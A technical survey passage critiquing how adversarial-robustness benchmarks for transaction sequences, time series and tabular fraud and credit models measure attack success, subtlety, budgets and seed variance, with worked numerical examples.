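The 2021 paper also states that changing no more than two events on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. In its main black-box results, this holds in only one case, where an attack that appended two events one at a time changed 88% of predictions on Age 2.

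The last column shows attacks on an LSTM that were built using a CNN, which looks for short patterns. These attacks were markedly weaker on Age 2, as the paper reports for differing architectures in general, but not on Age 1, where appending worked better than it did with matching GRUs. In another test on Age 1, attacks built using a GRU changed 98% of a CNN's predictions. Results from a single pair of models therefore don't show how well black-box attacks work in general.

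The limit on the payment's size mattered little. With a single payment appended on Age 1, the attack changed 91% of predictions when the limit was 300 currency units and 96% when it was 100,000. But one appended payment shouldn't do so much better than the four in the table, which changed 53%. The attacker may have had access to the target model in this experiment, though the paper doesn't say so.

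### Realistic events that are easy to detect

The 2021 study measured how ordinary the altered histories looked and trained a separate GRU to detect each attack. Besides the two FGSM attacks, it tested Sampling Fool, which draws plausible events from a language model and keeps the most damaging version. These are the results on Age 1:

| Attack | Variety of codes used | Codes already in the customer's history | Perplexity | Detector accuracy |
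|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling Fool, replacing | 62% | 80% | 4.28 | 50.0% |
| Sampling Fool, appending | 77% | 58% | 6.01 | 99.8% |
| FGSM, replacing | 15% | 57% | 4.71 | 49.3% |
| FGSM, appending | 8% | 11% | 17.76 | 100.0% |

Variety is the number of distinct codes divided by the vocabulary size, so the appending version of FGSM used about 15 of the 187 merchant codes. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a sequence, so a lower value means a more ordinary sequence. Half of the detector's test histories were altered, so 50% is no better than guessing.

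The detector caught nearly all appended events, including the plausible ones from the language model. Appended events are always at the end, which may make them easier to find than two replacements somewhere among 86 payments. On the other three datasets, detectors correctly classified at least 96.7% of appending attacks and real histories combined. Their accuracy on replacements varied more, from 42% to 95%.

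Such a detector would be less useful to a bank than its accuracy suggests. If it is 99.5% accurate on both real and altered histories, and one history in 1,000 is altered, it raises about five false alarms for every attack it catches.

### A tournament on two bank datasets

A search of arXiv for work since 2025 on attacks against event-sequence and transaction models found no benchmark that runs a common set of attacks across many datasets. The closest equivalent, *Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023), describes a competition between attackers and defenders, followed by a test of the leading methods on two bank datasets.

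The main dataset, on credit default, has at least 300 transactions per customer. An attack could change up to ten of them, or about 3% of a 300-event history, and each new amount had to fall within the usual range for its merchant code. These are some of the AUROC scores:

| Model | No attack | Ten random changes | Attack guided by the network | Attack guided by boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
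| Neural network (GRU) | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.692 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378 |
| Several tree ensembles with a filter | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.716 |

Each attack made the model that guided it worse than guessing, but damaged the other kind of model only slightly more than random changes did. The second dataset, on customers leaving a bank, shows the same pattern. Three changes guided by the network cut the network's AUROC from 0.767 to 0.369, while three guided by trees cut it only to 0.719.

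Random edits alone cause most of the drop from 0.742 to 0.719 for boosted trees. Without random edits as a comparison, the drop would look like a modest success for the attack. *Looking around you*, by contrast, presents random changes to categories as an adversarial attack.

Before the model makes its prediction, the filter removes transactions that look altered. It worked well here, but its designers trained it on several of the attacks, so its performance against other attacks is less certain. The competition let attackers replace past transactions, so its results apply to attackers who can alter the bank's records, not to ordinary customers.

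Zaytsev and colleagues also conclude that a model can safely ignore the order of transactions when predicting default. Anyone building a sequence benchmark should check whether this holds for their dataset by shuffling the events, retraining the model and comparing its accuracy. If shuffling doesn't change the accuracy, the dataset can't be used to test whether a model is robust to changes in order.

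### Moving events in time

Chakraborty and colleagues' attack, PermTPP, first chooses a new order for the events and then adjusts their times to match. Its targets predict the type and time of the next event. The table shows how often they predicted the type correctly, in percent:

| Dataset | No attack | PGD, white-box | PermTPP, white-box | PermTPP, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 43.7 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 16.0 |
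| Twitter | 60.5 | 59.9 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| Electricity | 93.0 | 92.9 | 88.0 | 91.9 |
| Health | 63.7 | 63.6 | 42.6 | 61.7 |

In most of the black-box tests, the attacker's model differed from the target only in its training seed. Even so, the loss on the health data shrank from 21 points to two. The attack depends so heavily on one trained copy of the model that the 21-point loss is little evidence of what an outsider could do.

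Chakraborty and colleagues couldn't give the attacks equal edit distances because the older methods have no direct way to control the distance. They kept the differences within 10%, much closer than in the 2020 bank experiments. The PGD results also show why type and time predictions both need a score. On Taobao, PGD cut the accuracy of the model's type predictions by more than half but improved its time predictions, reducing their average error from 0.973 to 0.708.

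### Noise in numerical time series

Research on numerical series has had common datasets for longer. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) adapted image attacks to the UCR archive, a public collection of more than 100 datasets, and released altered series for each dataset. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) reports that its target models were vulnerable on all 42 UCR datasets it tested.

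Siddiqui, Dengel and Ahmed (2020) compared established defences in *Benchmarking Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Time-Series Data*. They considered only $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so their benchmark doesn't cover attackers who can make a large change at a few time steps. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) continues this work with two classifiers and six white-box attacks on UCR data.

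An attack on a series can be easy to see even with a small $\ell_\infty$ budget, because jagged noise stands out on a smooth curve. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, measured this on six UCR datasets and four kinds of network. They scored attacks by the target's errors and by a detector's errors, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A repeated version of FGSM scored 0.861 against the targets but only 0.239 against the detectors. Adding the detector's output to the attack's objective raised the score against the detectors to 0.878 and lowered the score against the targets to 0.744. They seem to have used the same detector to guide the attack and to score it, so a new detector trained on the concealed attacks might catch many more of them.

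Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six pretrained forecasting models on eight datasets. Their budget limits both the number of changed time steps and the size of each change:

$$\|\delta\|_0 \le rL \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\mathrm{var}(x)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the input and $r$ is the share of steps the attacker may change. The variance is an odd choice because it is in squared units, so the size of the permitted change relative to the standard deviation depends on the unit of measurement. For a series with a standard deviation of 2 kilowatts, ε = 0.25 permits a change of 1 kilowatt, or half a standard deviation. If the same series is recorded in watts, the formula permits a change of 500 standard deviations. Standardising every series first removes the problem.

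Zhang and colleagues also report that lengthening the input from 128 steps to 512 increases the error under PGD more than sevenfold when $r$ is 0.5. They conclude that longer inputs amplify attacks. But the attacker could change 64 steps of the shorter input and 256 of the longer one, so both the length and the number of edits changed. A second run with 64 edits at both lengths would separate the two effects.

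The time steps closest to the forecast were the most sensitive, so Zhang and colleagues' attacks usually change the end of the input. The choice of attack can also hide a weakness. For example, the TimeMoE model lost more accuracy to a query-based attack than to PGD on all eight datasets, which suggests gradient masking.

Many monitoring systems read a series through overlapping windows, so attacking each window separately could give the same measurement several values. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) avoids this by finding a single change that works as the window moves along a signal from a particle accelerator. The change fooled the classifier throughout the targeted stretch, but the experiment used only one recording.

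In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), the effect of an attack that must evade a detector depends strongly on the dataset. The attack multiplied the forecasting error by 5.7 on San Francisco traffic data but raised it by only 14% on river flow and 0.3% on US births. The births data aren't necessarily safe, since another attack, tested against a simpler detector, multiplied the error on the same data by 2.4.

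### Features calculated from the history

Many fraud detectors use aggregates of the sequence, such as a customer's average payment or the number of recent payments at a card terminal, rather than the sequence itself. The four payments in the example history add up to $274.59, an average of $68.65. If the customer buys a $10 book, the average falls to $56.92. The experimenter has to recalculate these aggregates after each edit, as with a loan's instalment.

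An attack that edits the average directly gives the attacker too much power. It could change $68.65 to $20, whereas a customer would have to make eleven extra payments of $1 to bring the average that low.

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, show how much control over aggregates can matter. They simulated card payments and tested two attacks. Mimicry copies the statistics of genuine payments, while FRAUD-RLA learns from the detector's decisions which payments get through. These are the success rates, using the best version of mimicry and averaging FRAUD-RLA over its first 4,000 attempts:

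| Features the attacker sets | Random forest, mimicry | Random forest, FRAUD-RLA | Neural network, mimicry | Neural network, FRAUD-RLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including aggregates | 86% | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Only those of the payment itself | 26% | 28% | 33% | 97% |

Both attacks were far less successful against the random forest when they could not control the aggregates. FRAUD-RLA did better against the neural network with less control, probably because it searched less well when it had more values to choose.

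In this simulation, the attacker either sets the aggregates freely or has no influence on them. Repeated fraud on one card gives the attacker partial influence, because each payment changes the aggregates for the next. Lunghi and colleagues argue that a thief usually doesn't know the card's history, so even an attacker who can shift an average may not know its starting value.

### Lengths, positions and splits

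The same number of edits is a smaller change to a longer history. Four appended events equal 9% of the average history length in the Age 2 data but 1.5% in the default data. On the client-leaving data, Fursov and colleagues found in 2021 that longer histories were harder to attack and that successful attacks on them needed more edits. A benchmark should therefore report results by history length as well as an overall average.

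The three studies of bank transactions differ on nearly every control that a sequence benchmark needs:

| Control | 2020 study | 2021 study | Tournament, default data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per sequence | 10 on average | 43 to 268 on average | 300 in the organisers' network |
| Positions open to edits | all | all, or only the end | all |
| Edits per sequence | about 1 to 7 on average | about 2 to 15 on average | at most 10 |
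| Amount bins | 10 | 100 | 100 in the organisers' network |
| Split | not stated | 65% for the target, 35% for the substitute | different customers in each fold |
| Aggregates | token counts, recalculated | none | recalculated from the edited sequence |

Splitting the data needs particular care because one customer can supply several sequences. The 2021 study lists 3,951,115 transactions from 6,886 customers for Age 2, or about 574 each, but gives an average sequence length of 42.5. Either the researchers discarded most of each history or they cut it into pieces. If they split those pieces at random, the target and substitute models may have been trained on the same customers, which would make the attack look more transferable than it is. For the default data, the listed totals work out at about nine transactions per customer, which can't be right if the average sequence has 268 events.

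Splitting by customer prevents this overlap, and the tournament did so by using new customers at every stage. A customer split doesn't test a model on a later period, though, and none of the three papers describes a split by date. An experimenter could combine the two splits by testing on other customers' later histories. Any appended payment would also need a timestamp between the customer's last real payment and the bank's prediction.

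## Scores, and which records they count

Two researchers can run the same attack on the same model, produce identical altered records and still report very different success rates. The rate depends on whether they count records the model misclassified before the attack, whether they score one class or all of them, and how they treat invalid records.

### One batch, eighteen success rates

Take an invented batch of 100 loan applications, in which 40 borrowers would default and 60 would repay. Before the attack, the model flags 30 of the 40 bad loans and approves 54 of the 60 good ones, so its clean accuracy is 84%. The attack alters those 84 applications and leaves the other 16 alone:

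| Applications attacked | Number | Fooled the model, valid | Fooled the model, invalid | Didn't fool it, valid | Didn't fool it, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | 30 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Good loans | 54 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 10 |

These counts support eighteen different success rates:

| Classes | Which records count | Invalid records count like any other | Invalid records count as failures | Invalid records discarded |
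|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | only those correct before the attack | 44/84 = 52% | 21/84 = 25% | 21/48 = 44% |
| Both | all, with earlier errors as successes | 60/100 = 60% | 37/100 = 37% | 37/64 = 58% |
| Both | all, with only changed predictions as successes | 44/100 = 44% | 21/100 = 21% | 21/64 = 33% |
| Bad loans | only those correct before the attack | 20/30 = 67% | 12/30 = 40% | 12/19 = 63% |
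| Bad loans | all, with earlier errors as successes | 30/40 = 75% | 22/40 = 55% | 22/29 = 76% |
| Bad loans | all, with only changed predictions as successes | 20/40 = 50% | 12/40 = 30% | 12/29 = 41% |

Published benchmarks use different cells of this table. The benchmark by He and colleagues counts every wrong prediction in both classes and doesn't check validity, so it would report 60%. Simonetto and colleagues score only the critical class and treat invalid records as failures. They would report a robust accuracy of 45%, which is 100% minus the success rate when earlier errors count. The kernel-machine study by Yadav and colleagues discards invalid records, and so does FraudBench's filter, according to its description.

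To compare attacks, it makes sense to count only records that the model classified correctly beforehand, because an attack deserves no credit for the model's own errors. Robust accuracy over all records is better for comparing models, since those errors matter to whoever uses the model. If nobody discards records and the attack corrects no errors, one figure gives the other:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate on correct records})$$

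In the batch, 84% × (1 − 25%) = 63%. The same formula converts He and colleagues' published success rates into rates on correctly classified records. Their plain neural network is 83.4% accurate on Adult, so FGSM's published rate of 30% means it fooled the network on about 16% of the records the network had classified correctly. On COMPAS, the same conversion lowers C&W's rate from 42% to about 14%.

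Another weakness of counting changed predictions is that a change can go in either direction. Zeng and colleagues count a flip whenever the prediction changes, whatever the true class. On the simulated card payments, their repaired and frozen attack produced 13 valid flips in a test set with roughly 155 frauds. The attack hid about 8% of the frauds if all 13 flips were frauds that escaped detection, but none if they were all genuine payments that the model now blocks.

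### High recall and many false alarms

Attacking only the critical class is realistic, since a phisher wants malicious addresses to look legitimate, not the reverse. But it means that "clean accuracy" in TabularBench is recall, the share of the critical class that the model catches, and "robust accuracy" is the recall that remains after the attack. Neither figure falls when the model flags a legitimate address.

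The adversarially trained networks on phishing data show why this matters. Simonetto and colleagues publish the first four columns of figures below, all in percent. The last two follow from them, because half the addresses are phishing:

| Network | Recall before attack | Recall after attack | Precision before attack | Overall accuracy before attack | Legitimate addresses flagged | Overall accuracy after attack |
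|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 99.5 | 91.8 | 62.6 | 70.0 | 59 | 66 |
| STG | 94.3 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 22 | 84 |
| VIME | 93.4 | 69.8 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 8 | 81 |
| TabTransformer | 93.9 | 56.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 8 | 74 |
| RLN | 95.2 | 56.2 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 9 | 74 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. TabNet looks like the most robust network by recall after the attack, but it also flags 59% of legitimate addresses. Ranking the networks by this recall exactly reverses their order by overall accuracy before the attack. The last column assumes that attackers alter every phishing address and nobody alters the legitimate ones. On that measure, STG comes first and TabNet last.

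A model that always raises the alarm would score 100% before and after any attack. One of the benchmark's Lending Club models, a TabNet with adversarial training and synthetic data, does this, and its overall accuracy is 20.1%, the share of loans that default. In a 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard's botnet results for STG, the top model is similar. It has 98.3% robust accuracy but a precision of 1.3%, which means about 78 false alarms for each botnet connection it catches. STG with ordinary training and no synthetic data has 95.3% robust accuracy and a precision of 98.2%, and most network operators would surely prefer it.

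In their appendix, Simonetto and colleagues report precision and overall accuracy for every model, but they omit models whose performance collapsed from their main figures. The phishing TabNet did not collapse completely, and its score of 91.8% appears in the main results table without its false-alarm rate.

One-class scores can also make a model look worse than it is. On Lending Club, adversarial training lowers STG's robust accuracy from 53.6% to 12.1%, mostly by making the network flag fewer loans. Even without an attack, the retrained network catches only 15.6% of defaults, compared with 66.4% before. Of the defaults that each version catches, 78% are still caught under attack after retraining, compared with 81% before. Matching the models' cut-offs before the attack would prevent both kinds of mistake.

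### Precision and recall for rare classes

Overall accuracy is of little use when fraud is rare. PR-AUC instead measures how near the top the frauds come when the model sorts payments from most to least suspicious. Lowering the cut-off step by step gives a precision and a recall at each point, and PR-AUC is the area under the resulting curve. One common way to calculate it, for $m$ frauds at ranks $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_m$, is

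$$\text{PR-AUC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{k}{r_k}.$$

Suppose a test set has 1,000 payments, four of them fraudulent, and an attack pushes the frauds down the list:

| | Ranks of the frauds | PR-AUC | AUROC | Frauds in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0.75 | 0.998 | 4 |
| After attack | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0.05 | 0.952 | 0 |

A bank that can investigate ten payments catches every fraud before the attack and none after it. PR-AUC falls sharply, but AUROC barely changes, because each fraud still ranks above more than 900 genuine payments.

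PR-AUC is harder to compare across datasets, since a random ranking scores roughly the share of positive cases, which is 0.035 on IEEE-CIS and 0.2 on Lending Club. Zeng and colleagues report that an unconstrained attack lowers their network's PR-AUC by 82.6% on IEEE-CIS and by 65.9% on Lending Club. The attack did more damage on Lending Club, even though the percentage drop is smaller. It ranked nearly all the defaulters below the borrowers who repaid, which brought the score to its minimum, so 65.9% is about the largest drop possible. On IEEE-CIS, the attacked model still scores about twice as high as a random ranking.

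The mix of classes in the test set matters for the same reason. If the experimenter kept only a tenth of the genuine payments in the example, PR-AUC after the attack would rise from 0.05 to about 0.34, with the same model and frauds. A paper should therefore give the share of positive cases next to every PR-AUC.

### Four measures of subtlety

Success rates don't show how conspicuous the altered records are. He and colleagues add four measures, where lower always means subtler. The example is the applicant who raises a stated income from $48,000 to $68,000, with incomes from $0 to $200,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000:

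| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | average $\ell_2$ distance between original and altered records | 0.1 |
| Sparsity | average number of columns changed | 1 |
| Deviation | share of altered records that are outliers in the dataset | depends on the other columns |
| Sensitivity | sum of each numerical column's change divided by its standard deviation | 0.67 |

Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how columns vary together. For a record $x'$, column means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $V$, it is

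$$\sqrt{(x'-\mu)\,V^{-1}\,(x'-\mu)^{\top}}.$$

Suppose income and loan amount have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A second applicant, whose income is two standard deviations above average and whose loan is two below, has a distance of 6.3. At the 5% level, the cut-off for two columns is about 2.4, so only the second applicant is an outlier.

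This cut-off assumes bell-shaped data. On the breast cancer dataset, even C&W and DeepFool, which make small changes, have outlier rates of 67% to 93%. He et al. suggest that the data are tightly clustered, but many of the original records may also be outliers by this test. Measuring the outlier rate for unaltered records would show whether they are.

The results show a clear trade-off between success and subtlety. On Adult, across the four models:

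| Attack | Average $\ell_2$ distance | Outlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.00 to 0.13 | 14% to 34% |
| DeepFool | 0.30 to 0.41 | 20% to 46% |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD | mostly 0.64 to 1.96, up to 4.42 for PGD | about 100% |

Across all datasets, He and colleagues find that FGSM, BIM and PGD usually succeed but make conspicuous changes. C&W makes subtle changes but often fails, while DeepFool mostly succeeds with subtle changes. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* combines the two goals by multiplying the success rate by one minus the outlier rate. For the plain network on Adult, this score would be between 22% and 33% for DeepFool and almost zero for FGSM. If the outlier rate also covers failed attempts, the product can be wrong, because successful records may be outliers more often than failed ones. Counting the successful records that aren't outliers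 avoids this problem.

He et al. combine their four measures differently, rescaling each one and taking the harmonic mean. They chose this mean because low values affect it strongly, which they expected to expose any weakness. But low values are good here, so one very good score can hide several bad ones. An attack with rescaled scores of 0.01, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69 gets a harmonic mean of 0.04, which makes it look subtler than an attack that scores 0.1 on all four. Reporting the four measures separately is safer.

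Some of the published values also need checking. According to the preprint, these measures use one budget per attack, which is 0.3 for FGSM. With that budget, the distance on the five columns of the phoneme dataset can be at most $0.3\sqrt{5} \approx 0.67$, yet FGSM's published distance for TabTransformer is 1.05. The published distances fit much better with the separate budgets that the appendix lists for each model. On house_16H, for example, the appendix lists an FGSM budget of 0.3 for the models with the larger distances and 0.1 for the others. That would by itself explain the threefold difference in distance, which He and colleagues attribute to the models' architecture.

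The sensitivity figures don't match their formula either. A column scaled from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so sensitivity on numerical data must be at least twice the $\ell_2$ distance. FGSM, BIM and PGD moved Higgs records by an $\ell_2$ distance of at least 0.19, but no published sensitivity exceeds 0.03. The code may compute the standard deviations on a different scale.

### AURORA's single score

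Silva and colleagues built AURORA, an open-source tool that combines several attacks and rates into one score from 0 to 100. They tried it on a CatBoost tree ensemble that they trained to detect network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical columns. On 1,000 test records, they ran BoundaryAttack, HopSkipJump and ZOO in their original forms. They then ran constrained versions, which restore valid categories and whole numbers after the attack, along with A2PM, which keeps its changes within user-set limits.

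AURORA discounts attacks that move records too far. It compares an attack's median distance $D$ with a threshold $T$, which adds 2 for each categorical column to the absolute medians of the numerical columns. It then multiplies the attack's success rate by

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & D \le T\\ 1 - 0.9\,(D-T)/T & T < D \le 2T\\ T/\big(20\,(D-1.5T)\big) & D > 2T. \end{cases}$$

The original, untargeted HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of predictions, but it produced category values in the thousands. With $D = 147.22$ and $T = 4.03$, the weight is 0.0014, which cuts the rate to 0.12%.

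The threshold is much more lenient towards changes of category. Switching one category for another adds 2 to the distance, and the two categorical columns contribute 4 of the threshold's 4.03. The constrained HopSkipJump has a median distance of 4.0, enough to change both the protocol and the connection state, so AURORA doesn't discount it. Using a median causes another problem, because one weight applies to the whole batch. If slightly more than half of an attack's records are absurd, AURORA discounts the realistic ones just as heavily.

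The final score combines three rates:

$$100 - \frac{\text{targeted success} + \text{changed predictions} + \text{loss of accuracy}}{3}$$

Targeted success is the share of records that the attack moves into a chosen class, here benign traffic. Loss of accuracy is relative to clean accuracy. AURORA discounts the first two rates but not the third. The standard score averages over attacks, and the worst-case score uses the strongest attack for each goal:

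| Attacks | Standard score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM and constrained versions | 65 | 13 |
| Original versions | 83 | 73 |

A2PM is the strongest suitable attack for both goals, with rates of 84.53%, 89.20% and 88.62%. Their mean is 87.45%, so the score is 12.55, which rounds to 13. For the original attacks, the three rates are 0.14%, 0.12% and 81.07%, which give a score of 73. Almost all of the 27 lost points come from the 81.07% rate, the only one AURORA doesn't discount. For the same attacks, the score would be 12 without any discounts and 99.9 with all three rates discounted. The 73 is therefore weak evidence of CatBoost's robustness. Silva and colleagues present the 83 and 73 as a warning that unsuitable attacks can make a weak model look robust.

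The three rates also count different records. The constrained, targeted BoundaryAttack has a success rate of 12.21%, or 90 of the 737 records that the model hadn't already classified as benign. Its rate of changed predictions is 10.9%, or 109 of all 1,000 records. A changed prediction can also be a correction, which AURORA still counts against the model. After the untargeted A2PM attack, 108 predictions were unchanged but 113 were correct, so the attack must have corrected at least five of the model's errors.

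Silva and colleagues require that the tool's adjustment never raise a rate, but one entry in the results breaks this rule. The rate for the constrained, untargeted BoundaryAttack rises from 9.4% to 10.2%, when it should have stayed at 9.4% because the attack's distance is below the threshold. The error barely affects the standard score and doesn't affect the worst case.

### Averages and worst cases

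The gap between 65 and 13 comes from averaging strong attacks with weak ones. ZOO changed no predictions, which is unsurprising for a method that estimates gradients on a tree ensemble. Leaving ZOO out would lower the standard score from 65 to about 53, and AURORA's label for the model would drop from "robust" to "moderately robust". Adding more attacks that don't work would raise the score again. An average over attacks is meaningful only if real attackers would choose their methods in the same proportions, but an attacker who can test several will use the best one.

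AURORA's worst case can still understate what an attacker could do, because it uses one attack for the whole batch. Suppose two attacks each break 30 of the 84 correctly classified loan applications, with no overlap, and a third breaks none. The three attacks break 20 applications on average, and the best one breaks 30, but an attacker who tries all three on each application breaks 60. TabularBench's Constrained Adaptive Attack also works record by record.

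### Two opposite claims about constraints

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that evaluations that ignore constraints overestimate robustness, while Silva and colleagues conclude that conventional evaluations may overestimate vulnerability because they treat impossible records like realistic ones. Both conclusions can be right because the two papers score invalid records differently.

In the loan batch, the attack ignored the rules and fooled the model on 44 of 84 applications, with 21 valid records among them. Suppose an attack that follows the rules from the start would find valid records that fool the model for 35 applications:

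| Attack and scoring | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ignores the rules, invalid records count as successes if they fool the model | 44/84 = 52% |
| Follows the rules | 35/84 = 42% |
| Ignores the rules, invalid records count as failures | 21/84 = 25% |

Counting invalid records as successes makes the model look more vulnerable than it is, as Silva and colleagues argue. In their experiment, HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of predictions in its original form and 42.9% in its constrained form. TabularBench counts invalid records as failures, so an attack that ignores the rules makes the model look safer than it is, as happened with RLN on the phishing data. Neither method measures how many valid records a better attack would have found.

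### One budget or a whole curve

A score at one budget can hide a failing attack. He and colleagues tested budgets from 0 to 1 and found that BIM succeeded less often against FT-Transformer as the budget grew. Its success rate fell from about 35% to almost zero on breast cancer data, and from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset. Anyone who tested only the largest budget would have thought the breast cancer model was nearly immune. When they cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the decline disappeared.

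Curves also show where the ranking of two models reverses as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained TabNet on phishing data has a robust accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for the best TabNet that also trained on synthetic records. At a budget of 5, Simonetto and colleagues report that the first model falls to zero while the second stays above 40%. The second also flags only about 20% of legitimate addresses, compared with 59% for the first, so its slightly lower robust accuracy at the standard budget is a poor reason to reject it.

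Choosing the budget at which each attack stops improving, as He and colleagues do, can hide differences between models. On house_16H, FGSM stops improving at a budget of 0.1 against the plain network and 0.3 against logistic regression. Comparing success rates at those two budgets would not show that FGSM needs three times the budget against logistic regression.

A benchmark can avoid choosing a budget by publishing, for each record, the smallest valid change that fooled the model in any attack. Robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of all records where the model was correct before the attacks and no attack fooled it with a valid change of size ε or less. A lender could look up the robust accuracy for whatever size of lie it considers plausible from an applicant.

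## Random seeds and the statistics of a comparison

Running an attack experiment twice with different random seeds usually gives different scores, even when the dataset, model type, attack and scoring rule stay the same. Before ranking two models, an experimenter needs to know whether the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce. The answer depends on which random choices the experimenter varied between runs.

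### Five places where chance enters

Three of the main tabular experiments handle these choices differently:

| Random choice | Simonetto and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsample of the dataset | none | 10% of rows | none |
| Split into training and test rows | apparently one | one per seed | one, with seed 42 |
| Initial weights | apparently one trained network per dataset and type | one network per seed | not stated |
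| Start of the attack | five seeds | one per seed | not stated |
| Rows attacked | the same sample each time | whole test set | whole test set |

Zeng and colleagues change the split, the weights and the attack together with each seed, so the spread across their three seeds includes variation from all of these but can't show which matters most. They don't say whether each seed also gets a new subsample.

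With a single split, the size of the test set limits how precisely an attack's success rate can be estimated. The test sets in He et al. range from 114 to 200,000 rows. If an attack succeeds half the time, the choice of rows alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points on the smallest set and 0.2 on the largest. Their published article averages five runs, but if all five use the same split, averaging doesn't reduce that margin.

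### What a small margin leaves out

Simonetto and colleagues report margins as small as 0.1 points in their paper on the Constrained Adaptive Attack, such as 53.6% ± 0.1 for STG's robust accuracy on Lending Club. These margins seem to cover only the randomness in the attack, because clean accuracy has no margin and every margin fell to 0.0 when they removed CAPGD's random start. If the networks or test rows had also changed between runs, both clean accuracy and the results without the random start would have varied.

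The published scores also seem to come from attacks on only a sample of the loans. CAPGD cut RLN's accuracy on Lending Club from 68.3% to 0.2%. A drop that large on all of the roughly 61,000 defaulted loans in the test set would require more than 41,000 successful attacks, but the paper reports only about 6,700 across all datasets and networks. The published drops in accuracy fit that total if the attack ran on roughly 1,000 records per network. With 1,000 loans, the choice of loans alone gives STG's score a margin of error of about 3.1 points, about thirty times the published margin.

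### Why a model family needs retraining

Suppose a model family's robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points between splits, 6 between training runs and 1 between attack runs. A single score then has a variance of 16 + 36 + 1 = 53. Running the attack five times on one trained network reduces only the last part:

$$16 + 36 + \tfrac{1}{5} = 52.2$$

The average still has a standard error of 7.2 points. But the experimenter sees only the spread between attack runs, and so would report a standard error of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ points. If each of the five attack runs used a new split and a new network, the variance of the average would be 53/5 = 10.6 and the standard error 3.3 points.

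Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) give the general formula in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. If $k$ scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and share some random choices, which gives them an average correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

More repeats shrink only the first term. In the example, the five attack runs have a correlation of 52/53, so repeating them achieves almost nothing.

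Bouthillier and colleagues measured these effects on five tasks involving images, text and protein binding. Resampling the data caused the most variance, while changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Averaging 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights gave an estimate no more precise than averaging two fully independent runs. When they also varied the data split and the other random choices in training, 100 runs were as precise as between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task, with no extra computation.

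Robustness can vary far more than accuracy across seeds. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit-recognition networks that differed only in their seed. They measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a solver can prove that no change within the budget alters the prediction. The standard deviation was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy and 28.9 for certified robustness.

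The contrast is partly due to the experimental design. Le and Cao stopped each training run once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together. The 28.9 figure was also measured at a budget of 0.007, in a range where average certified robustness falls steeply, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Networks that differ by only 0.001 in the budget they withstand can therefore be about 30 points apart. Even so, a benchmark with one fixed budget could rank two such networks very differently after retraining.

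### The mean of several restarts, or the best

Suppose two networks each classify the same 80 loan applications correctly. On network A, an attack breaks the same 40 applications every time. On network B, it has a one-in-two chance of breaking each of the 80 on every run. The mean success rate is 50% for both. After five restarts, though, the attack has still broken only 40 applications on A, but about 78 on B, because

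$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^5 \approx 0.97 .$$

The mean over seeds describes an attacker who gets one try, while the combined result describes one who can rerun the attack privately and submit only an application that works. The combined result is the better estimate of robust accuracy, since a record that any run breaks isn't robust. Simonetto and colleagues give means in their accuracy tables but combine five seeds when they count the records that each attack can break.

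Picking the best of several trained networks rewards lucky training. Le and Cao split their 100 test images into halves to test whether a network's luck on one half carried over to the other. On digits, the correlation between networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.966. On photographs of frost on Mars, it was as low as 0.311, though with only 50 images in each half, chance may explain part of that. A lender who will use only one network can reasonably choose the best of ten, but should then measure it again on new records. A researcher comparing model families needs the average over all ten.

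### Ten frauds

FraudBench's card-fraud test set has only about ten frauds (284,807 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.0017 ≈ 9.7), and the training set has about 29. The plain neural network's clean PR-AUC was 0.683 ± 0.189 over three seeds.

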